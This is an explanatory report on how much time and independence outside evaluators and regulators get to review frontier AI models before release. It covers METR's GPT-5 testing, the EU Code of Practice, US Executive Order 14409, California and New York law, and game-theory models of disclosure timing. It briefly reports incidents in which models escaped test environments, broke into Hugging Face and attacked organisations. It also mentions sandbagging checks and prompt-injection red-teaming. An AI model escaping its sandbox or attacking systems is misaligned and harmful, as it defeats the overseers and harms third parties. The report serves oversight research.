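# The Timing and Independence of AI Safety Evaluations Before Release

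## How safety evaluations enter a release decision

Pre-release safety evaluation is the testing of a new AI model for dangerous capabilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards while its developer can still change it or hold it back. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus. Companies do much of the testing themselves and invite some outsiders to run additional tests. They share results with governments, partly because laws require it and partly because they have agreed to. The company usually picks the release date, which largely determines how long anyone else has to examine the model.

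A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. Outside testers get one or a few of these checkpoints. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, so the version testers evaluate can differ from the version the public gets.

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that all the models tested on 350 virology troubleshooting questions beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. In another test, 25 red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weak points) with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get GPT-5 to help them plan violence. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer every request, because refusals would hide what the model knows. Even with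 that version, the score is a lower bound on the model's capabilities, as OpenAI says of its own evaluations, because better prompting or tools could draw out more.

A system card is a public document in which a developer reports safety evaluation results and describes its safeguards. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model, so no one could have used the published card to check the company's claims before release. OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning in April 2026.

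A developer links test results to release decisions through a safety framework that it writes for itself. The framework sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required once a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High, which requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical, which also requires them during development, regardless of release plans. Applying the thresholds takes judgement. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines that threshold.

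At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. It can recommend approving deployment, evaluating further, or strengthening protections, as OpenAI explained in April 2025. Company leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The details may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) keeps the advisory group and the board committee, and describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and another before external deployment (release). Every step takes place within OpenAI and the foundation that controls it, so an outsider's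 finding changes a release only if someone inside acts on it or a law compels them to.

Several public bodies nonetheless have a duty or mandate to check what companies claim, whether or not they can block a release. They are the overseers:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives a Model Report on a model's risks from companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
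- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with five large developers and lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, runs its own tests to inform governments about frontier systems.
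- US state offices, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, take reports from developers under state law.

Private organisations also test models before release. The most relevant here is METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It counts as an external evaluator because it tests the model itself.

### The dates and the two windows

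Statements such as "outside experts tested the model before launch" don't distinguish between the dates of first access, preliminary results, model release, and the published report. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates the difference. The first two dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public information that miclchen drafted with an AI model, spot-checked, and tells readers to verify. They are therefore less certain than the release date, which OpenAI's system card confirms. The report's date comes from *Evaluation reports*, METR's index of its published work.

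| Date | What happens | GPT-5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Staff start using the model for practical work | Not in miclchen's timeline |
| First outside access | An external evaluator can use a checkpoint | 10 July |
| Preliminary results | The evaluator shares its first findings | 1 August |
| Delivery of the report | The full report reaches overseers or the public | 7 August |
| Release | People outside the company can use the model | 7 August |

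The access window is the time during which an external evaluator can use the model before release. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, it was at most 28 days, from 10 July to 7 August. That is 20 working days, which matches the minimum considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU Code. As miclchen notes, it is unclear whether METR kept its access until launch. METR said its evaluation lasted three weeks.

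The review window is the time between an overseer receiving the results and the release. It is negative if the results arrive after the release. The window was six days for the preliminary results, from Friday 1 August to the launch on Thursday 7 August, with three full working days in between. Only people who had seen those results could use that time, and an overseer who relied on METR's published report had a review window of zero.

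Between 1 and 7 August, OpenAI could still have changed mostly the system around the model. A developer can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, tighten filters or switch off a feature. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that such instructions are easy to modify but affect the model's output less than further training does. In an example from the same card, two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in a web page or email that the model will read. They identified 10 notable issues from 47 reported findings. OpenAI updated its safeguards before release and left some of the other risks for later work.

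Retraining a model produces a new checkpoint, which needs new tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) estimated that the institute's lightest, automated tests took a few days to run, and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its deepest tests, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks. On those figures, if OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 and kept the 7 August release date, the model would have reached the public before anyone outside the company had finished even the lightest tests. OpenAI could have narrowed the launch or postponed it, but only postponing it would have allowed time for a proper retest. METR's findings gave OpenAI no reason to postpone, because METR concluded that modest further development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to the catastrophic risks it had studied.

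GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented access window among the recent models in miclchen's compilation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had let METR evaluate the model more meaningfully than past models.

Counting days from first access can still overstate how long evaluators had, because the count should start when they receive the final version. METR published a day-by-day account of its next evaluation for OpenAI, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was to be the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, ten days after first access but only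 two days after learning of the possible bug.

A longer testing window does not solve this problem by itself. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may change so much over 20 working days that the version tested is too different from the one the company deploys. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but said that how similar the proxy must be to the final model is an open scientific question.

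First internal use also matters because some of the harms METR studies, such as AI systems drastically speeding up AI research, can begin inside the company without any release. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected future capabilities as if the model were already 60 days old, to allow for similar models that OpenAI might have been using internally. METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything about this. It later received confidential information and judged its final estimate sound, but readers cannot check that judgment. If evaluators get access only a month before launch, exposure to these risks may already have begun.

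### Four questions about independence

An evaluator's independence from the developer is separate from how much time it gets. Independence depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who controls its access and which version of the model it tests, and who controls what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others, as METR is.

Before release, only the developer has the model, so the developer decides who can test it. METR's index labels each evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The GPT-5 evaluation was a partnership, while those labelled "No company involvement" covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR evaluates models without their developers only after release. Under present arrangements, it can choose freely which models to evaluate if it gives up testing them before launch.

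METR keeps more financial distance from developers than many evaluators do. It accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free model use, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, though some decline. OpenAI adds that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but evaluators still have an interest in being invited back.

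Developers control which versions of a model outside evaluators can test and what else they can see. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access that included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Developers also give CAISI versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. METR introduced a checklist of questions for OpenAI with the GPT-5 evaluation, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. In the later Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. METR assumed that these assurances were true and did not verify them independently.

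METR is most restricted in what it can publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public require assessors to submit work for written approval before publishing it, and they class a model and all its outputs as confidential until the model is released. An evaluator therefore needs the developer's permission to give a public warning in the weeks when it could still affect the launch.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the Codex-Max report for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol carries the same notice of review and approval.

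None of these four answers determines how many days an evaluator gets. UK AISI, a government body with its own staff and mandate, had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, according to miclchen's figures. In 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers successive versions of GPT-4o for "several months before deployment", as the company wrote for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The dates in miclchen's compilation put the period closer to ten weeks. The red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent several weeks on GPT-5 across multiple checkpoints.

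A fully independent evaluator could get three days with a model, while a paid contractor could get three months. A rule that guarantees more time would not reduce the developer's control over publication, and a rule that lets a regulator choose the evaluator would not stop the developer from delivering the model less than a week before launch.

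## When the law requires reports and access

The main European and American rules on frontier models require developers to write safety reports, but none guarantees officials any time to review a model's test results before release. A developer can comply with the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by handing over its report on launch day. Early access under the US federal order is voluntary. Regulators have stronger powers once a model is public, especially in the EU.

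### What the EU Code requires before a launch

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, and the Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

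The seventh commitment covers the Model Report, which contains much more than a typical system card. The company must explain how it built the model, how it has used it and why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample. The company may redact only what national security law requires.

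But the Code sets separate deadlines for writing the report and delivering it. The company must write the report before it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.7, it must give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" the model goes on the market. A company that finishes its report on Monday and launches on Thursday can therefore withhold it until Thursday, which leaves the office no time to review it before release.

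Measure 7.7 also lets the company deliver up to 15 business days late, "to facilitate the placing on the market", if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay.

The interim report contains only what Measures 7.2 and 7.5 list. Measure 7.2 covers the company's justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed, including any part that outside evaluators played. Measure 7.5 covers changes that matter beyond a single model, such as a new training technique or model reasoning that is harder for humans to read. The company can submit the test results, the samples, the description of safeguards and the evaluators' own reports later. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the company's safety argument without most of the supporting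 evidence.

Suppose a company that has just signed the Code launches its first covered model on Thursday 4 February 2027 and uses the full delay:

- **21 January:** the last day for the company to approve its safety framework.
- **28 January:** the last day to give the AI Office that framework.
- **4 February:** launch. The interim report is due "without delay", with no fixed number of days.
- **25 February:** the last day to deliver the full Model Report.

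The AI Office receives the full report 21 days after the model's release. If the office then spent one to two weeks on tests as limited as UK AISI's quickest ones, the model would have been public for four or five weeks before the office had any results of its own.

The delay is hard to reconcile with the rest of the commitment, because a company that has already created the report before launch can send it in minutes. The extra time mainly helps a company whose report is not quite finished, and Samwald and colleagues give no reason for it beyond easing the launch. The good-faith condition gives the AI Office some leverage, since the office could refuse the delay to a company that had misled it, but refusal would only restore the launch-day deadline.

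The framework is the only document a new signatory must give the AI Office before launch. The company must approve it at least two weeks before launch and share it within five business days of approval, so the AI Office has it for about a week before launch. It covers the thresholds, the safeguards and whether input from governments can influence a decision to proceed, but it contains no results for the new model. The Code doesn't set a minimum period between later changes to the framework and launch, so a company could revise its thresholds in launch week and tell the AI Office up to five business days afterwards.

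The AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, or after they know that it will, which often happens during training. The AI Office should therefore know that a model is coming and have time to ask questions, but the notice requirement does not mean that officials get the test results any sooner.

The Code lets a company have its outside evaluators describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office instead of doing so itself. The evaluators submit this information when the company supplies its Model Report, so the timing still depends on the company, and reporting directly is not a reliable way around the deadline.

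A company also has to update its report when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or an upgrade that makes the model more capable. Before putting a deliberately changed model on the market, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report. Once the company's own governance process has approved, or "confirmed," an update, the company has five business days to share it. The 15-day delay is also available for updates.

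A company must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The second exception matters most for companies that release often, because they can skip the old model's update when the AI Office is about to receive a new model's report.

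The company also makes the release decision. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote and justified in its own framework. The Code does not require it to wait for a response from the AI Office, so it can release the model on the planned date even if officials have not read the report.

### What the Commission can do afterwards

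The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself, through an API or through deeper access, including to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission's AI Office far more control over a released model than any American body in this section has.

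Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the EU's powers as including evaluation before release. That is doubtful as a general description, because the Act sets no date by which a developer must open an unreleased model to the Commission, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. A company that refused to open a model before launch would therefore have a respectable legal argument.

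The first months of enforcement show how long the later route takes. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that officials had asked the largest companies how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

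In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the real internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

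The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Formal proceedings could start in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. If that timing holds, the case will open about five months after the Hugging Face attack, and any fine or restriction will come later. OpenAI released its next flagship model, Astra, during those months.

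Five months is slow compared with a model launch, but not for a regulator with new powers and a difficult case. As Virkkunen said, information requests are always the first step.

There is still a reasonable case for relying on later powers. A company that fears a large fine or a forced withdrawal has a reason to show the AI Office its results early and settle any objections before launch, even though no rule requires it to. Reviewing every report before release would also make the office a bottleneck for the whole market. And a complete report gives officials a record they can later use to check what the company knew.

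How well this works depends on whether anyone can undo the release. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so an order to withdraw it would take effect, although people might already have misused it. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download can't recall the copies. For those models, a power that starts at launch comes too late to remove the risk, and a fine can only deter the next company. There is no record yet of how strongly EU fines deter companies, because the Commission had fined neither company when KultureGeek reported on the case.

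### The American federal order

The only federal scheme here that gives officials access before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with AI developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which would get it early to help secure critical infrastructure.

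A draft of the order in May reportedly set the period at 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final wording, "up to 30 days," sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by granting access the day before its partners get the model. The period also ends on a date that the developer plans and can change.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though many summaries treat them as a period before public release. A developer could therefore give the government access on 1 March, its partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April. Officials would then have 60 days between first access and public launch, although their guaranteed use of the model might end after 30. The order also allows the developer to give the government access on 30 March and everyone else access the next day, which would leave officials one day.

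The order also covers only some dangers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about which models it covers, PBS reported.

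The order gives officials no power to stop a launch. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to PBS, the White House wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. A bill that representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make a 30-day NSA review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but it had only reached committee.

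The terms companies agree to when they join the framework are still secret. The administration finalised the framework around 1 August and planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which gave no details of its contents. By 10 September the White House had not released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for its publication, according to Semafor.

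The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to many federal records, and it sued on 1 September. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the government refused to release the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version appears to have come out by early December.

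The government's list of withheld records gives some idea of how the scheme works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently helping to decide who got models early before they had finished writing down the process.

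Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The text of the order doesn't support that, and the messages concern early access for partners, not permission for a public launch. But the claim isn't unreasonable. AI companies have good reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government, and a voluntary framework can still commit its members to wait for an answer once they have joined. Seven unpublished pages would probably settle the question. Until someone releases them, nobody outside the scheme can say whether officials get two days or 30 with a model, or what happens if they find a problem.

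The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, doesn't fill this gap. The milestones its signatories agreed on in December concern auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### California and New York

Unlike the federal order, state law is binding, but it gives officials no more time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

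A developer can publish the report at the same moment it opens the model to customers, and state officials have no right to an earlier copy. If a company fails to publish the report, or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% or more in the EU. The act does not let the attorney general delay or block a launch because the report is unconvincing.

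New York's legislature came closer to restricting releases when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the state could have sued over the launch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers. The amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach of requiring publication and reporting.

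The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The office's staff could become well-informed readers of safety reports, but like California's officials, they may not see the reports until the day a model is released.

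The table lists what each instrument guarantees. A window of zero means a developer can comply by delivering on the day of release.

| Instrument | Recipient | Due date relative to release | Guaranteed review window | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | AI Office | By release | Zero | No waiting period; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
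| EU Code, Model Report with full delay | AI Office | Up to 15 business days after | Minus 15 business days | Same |
| EU Code, first safety framework | AI Office | Approved two weeks before, shared within five business days | About one week, without the new model's results | Same |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Zero | None in the order; framework unpublished |
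| California SB 53, transparency report | The public | Before or at release | Zero | None |
| California SB 53, internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule; not tied to release | Zero | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public and the state | Before or at release | Zero | None |

### Why internal use mostly escapes these deadlines

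Most of these deadlines depend on a release, so they do little about a model that a company uses only internally, even though internal use can lead to some of the harms that METR studies.

Under California law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Access for its own employees doesn't count, nor does access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. In the EU, the deadline for the Model Report depends on when the company first supplies the model on the EU market. A company could therefore use a model internally for months, then launch it in the United States, and not have to send the AI Office a report until it brought the model to the EU.

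Recital 97, an introductory passage in the AI Act, partly addresses companies that build their own models into products. It treats such a model as being on the market unless the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products is an internal tool or essential to the service. The answer could decide whether a Model Report is due before anyone outside the company has used the model.

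The Code does cover internal use. Companies commit to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they define themselves, and to continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. Companies therefore have to do some of the evaluation work during internal use, but outsiders normally see the report only at launch.

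If staff in the calendar example above had been using the model for 60 days before launch, the allowance that METR made for similar models in its projections for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have started on 6 December. The full Model Report could arrive 81 days later, on 25 February. If the company never released the model, the launch deadline for a Model Report would never apply.

The dispute over the Hugging Face attack is partly about this gap. Punto Informatico reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, and the exemption for research before a model reaches the market supports them. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from the *development* of those models, which is hard to do if everything before release is exempt. According to Newsit, Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could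 treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Commission official's position falls between these readings, holding that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would not give the AI Office information about a model that stays inside the company and causes no visible trouble, which is when a warning would be most useful.

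Signatories of the Code also commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including one in which a model copies itself out of the company) and ten for a death. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it doesn't start if the company doesn't know what its agents are doing, which Virkkunen said was sometimes the case.

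Of the rules discussed here, only California's require regular reports whether or not a model has been released or caused harm. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This improves on the EU's arrangements because officials can learn about a risk from a model that the company has no plans to sell.

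The reporting requirement still leaves the developer with a lot of control. The office receives a summary, not the test results, and the summary covers only the assessments the company has made. A model's whole launch cycle can also fall between two summaries. A developer that sent its last summary on 1 December, gave staff a new model on 6 December and launched it on 4 February would not have to send the next one until 1 March.

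## Theory: what control over the date gives a developer

Economists and political scientists studied agenda control, the power to decide what a decision-maker considers and when, long before anyone tested AI models. Their work suggests that a developer that sets its own release date can get a much shorter review than an overseer wants, even if the overseer has a legal right to refuse.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

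*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law, perhaps last year's budget or nothing at all. The superintendent wants to spend as much as possible, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to that level.

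Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is $4 million, the superintendent can get $16 million. If it is $8 million, he can get only $12 million, and if it is $10 million or more, he can't get voters to approve any increase. Romer and Rosenthal proved that, in general, the worse the fall-back is for voters, the more the proposer gains.

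An overseer is in a similar position if it can accept the review period on offer or try to block the launch, but can't set the date itself. Suppose it wants 20 days, and each missing day costs it one unit. The developer wants no review. Blocking the launch would mean a legal fight and angry customers, which the overseer dislikes as much as losing 15 days of review. It therefore accepts any offer of *t* days for which

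20 − *t* ≤ 15, or *t* ≥ 5.

A developer that knows this offers five days. The overseer gets a quarter of the time it wanted, despite having a veto.

Now suppose the law makes "no release until reviewed" the default outcome, meaning what happens if the overseer does nothing. Both sides want the same things as before, but the overseer no longer has to stop anything, and refusing a short review leaves it only two units worse off, because of extra friction with the company. It accepts a review of *t* days only if 20 − *t* ≤ 2, so the developer has to offer at least 18 days.

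The offer equals 20 minus the loss from refusing, or zero if that loss exceeds 20. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the offer depends on the default.

| What happens if the overseer refuses the offer | Cost of refusing | Developer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| The model comes out with no review | 20 | 0 days |
| The overseer has to block the launch | 15 | 5 days |
| The model comes out after a guaranteed 10 days | 10 | 10 days |
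| The model stays unreleased until the review ends | 2 | 18 days |

Executive Order 14409 puts US agencies roughly in the first row. An agency that turns down two days of access has no right to more, so it is better off accepting the two days.

A drastic power can be weak if others know its holder is reluctant to use it. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering a bill to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They warned that it could increase waste in programmes that Congress would never allow to close, because an agency could ask for a large budget and leave Congress to choose between that and nothing. The European Commission may face a similar problem with its power to withdraw a model, because developers can guess how reluctant officials would be to take a tool away from people who already depend on it.

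Romer and Rosenthal assume that there is only one vote, that the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept, and that the proposer can't change the fall-back. None of these assumptions fits AI very well. A developer can make refusal more disruptive by announcing a launch date and signing up customers. An overseer that deals with the same company several times a year might refuse a poor offer once to get better ones later.

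The developer's uncertainty also helps the overseer. Suppose the developer thinks the overseer would lose either 15 units or five by blocking, with equal probability, and that a block would delay the launch by 60 days. The overseer would reject an offer of five days half the time, making the average delay 32.5 days. It would always accept 15 days, so the developer would offer 15.

### What a late report reveals

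An overseer that can't control the date might still learn something from it. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, modelled someone who holds private information and wants to look good on a fixed date, such as election day. Releasing the information early gives the audience more time to check it, but also makes it more credible, because someone with something to hide would have waited.

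Good senders in this model release their information as soon as they have it, while bad senders tend to wait. If both kinds released at the same time, the audience would learn nothing from the date, and bad senders would wait to avoid scrutiny. In the basic version of the model, if only good senders released early, bad senders would copy them to gain complete trust. In equilibrium, the audience trusts later releases less, by just enough to offset what a bad sender gains from the shorter scrutiny.

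The formulas in the working version of Gratton and colleagues' paper (2017) can be applied to a model launch. Suppose a launch is 20 days away and half of all developers in this position have a seriously flawed model. Suppose also that scrutiny exposes a flaw at a rate of 0.1 per day and that results become ready at a rate of 0.05 per day. A developer with a flawed model would then never report its results in the first nine days, because the risk of exposure would be too high.

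An overseer that received a report on day 5 could be sure that the model was sound. If the report arrived on day 12, the overseer should put the chance that the model was sound at 58% before reading it. That chance falls to 43% for a report on day 15 and 34% for one on day 20.

The paper's best real-world evidence comes from companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Gratton and colleagues looked at US offerings from 1983 to 2016 and found that companies whose shares later underperformed the market tended to leave less time between announcing the offering and the first day of trading. The pattern fits their prediction well for returns over five years, in 403 offerings. Over three years, in 529 offerings, weaker companies also tended to leave less time, but a statistical test rejected the precise ordering that the model predicts. Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that they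 can't show that the weaker companies chose short gaps for strategic reasons.

They found a similar pattern in US presidential scandals, where false allegations tended to appear closer to the election than true ones. But their sample included only 15 scandals over the full presidential terms, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.114).

An overseer can draw this inference only if it knows roughly when the results were ready and the developer could have sent them earlier. The developer must also care what the overseer thinks on launch day. If the overseer has no influence over the launch, a developer with a sound model gains little by reporting early, and every developer may as well report late.

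Competition can make a report's date almost useless as a sign of a serious flaw. Suppose 5% of models have such a flaw, and reports arrive late for 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. A model whose report is late has a 17% chance of being flawed. If a rival's launch pushes developers to hurry their releases, so that reports on 70% of sound models also arrive late, that chance falls to 6%, barely above the original 5%.

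Ordinary delays have the same effect. Nothing suggests, for example, that OpenAI planned the late news of a possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Gratton and colleagues similarly argue that voters in elections can't dismiss every last-minute scandal as fake, because people discover some real ones late. Flawed models might also take longer to test, in which case a late report would still be a warning about the model but not evidence of bad faith.

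Legal deadlines can also hide what a report's timing would otherwise reveal. If the law lets every company deliver its report on launch day, a company that does so has an innocent explanation. The general model allows outcomes in which nobody releases information early, but only if the audience would treat an early release as suspicious. Gratton and colleagues rule out these outcomes as implausible. An overseer could help by making clear that it welcomes early reports.

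In another model, by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, audiences respond better to later disclosures, according to Gratton and colleagues. But the audience in that model can verify a claim instantly. Safety evaluations take days or weeks to check, so the model in which scrutiny takes time fits them better.

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies an informed adviser who wants a decision made earlier or later than the decision-maker does. It finds that an adviser who prefers to wait often reveals everything they know. Developers usually want to launch sooner than their overseers would like, so overseers can't count on them to disclose as fully.

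### Why silence doesn't always look bad

According to a well-known argument, companies will disclose everything even without a law requiring it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can keep quiet or be vague.

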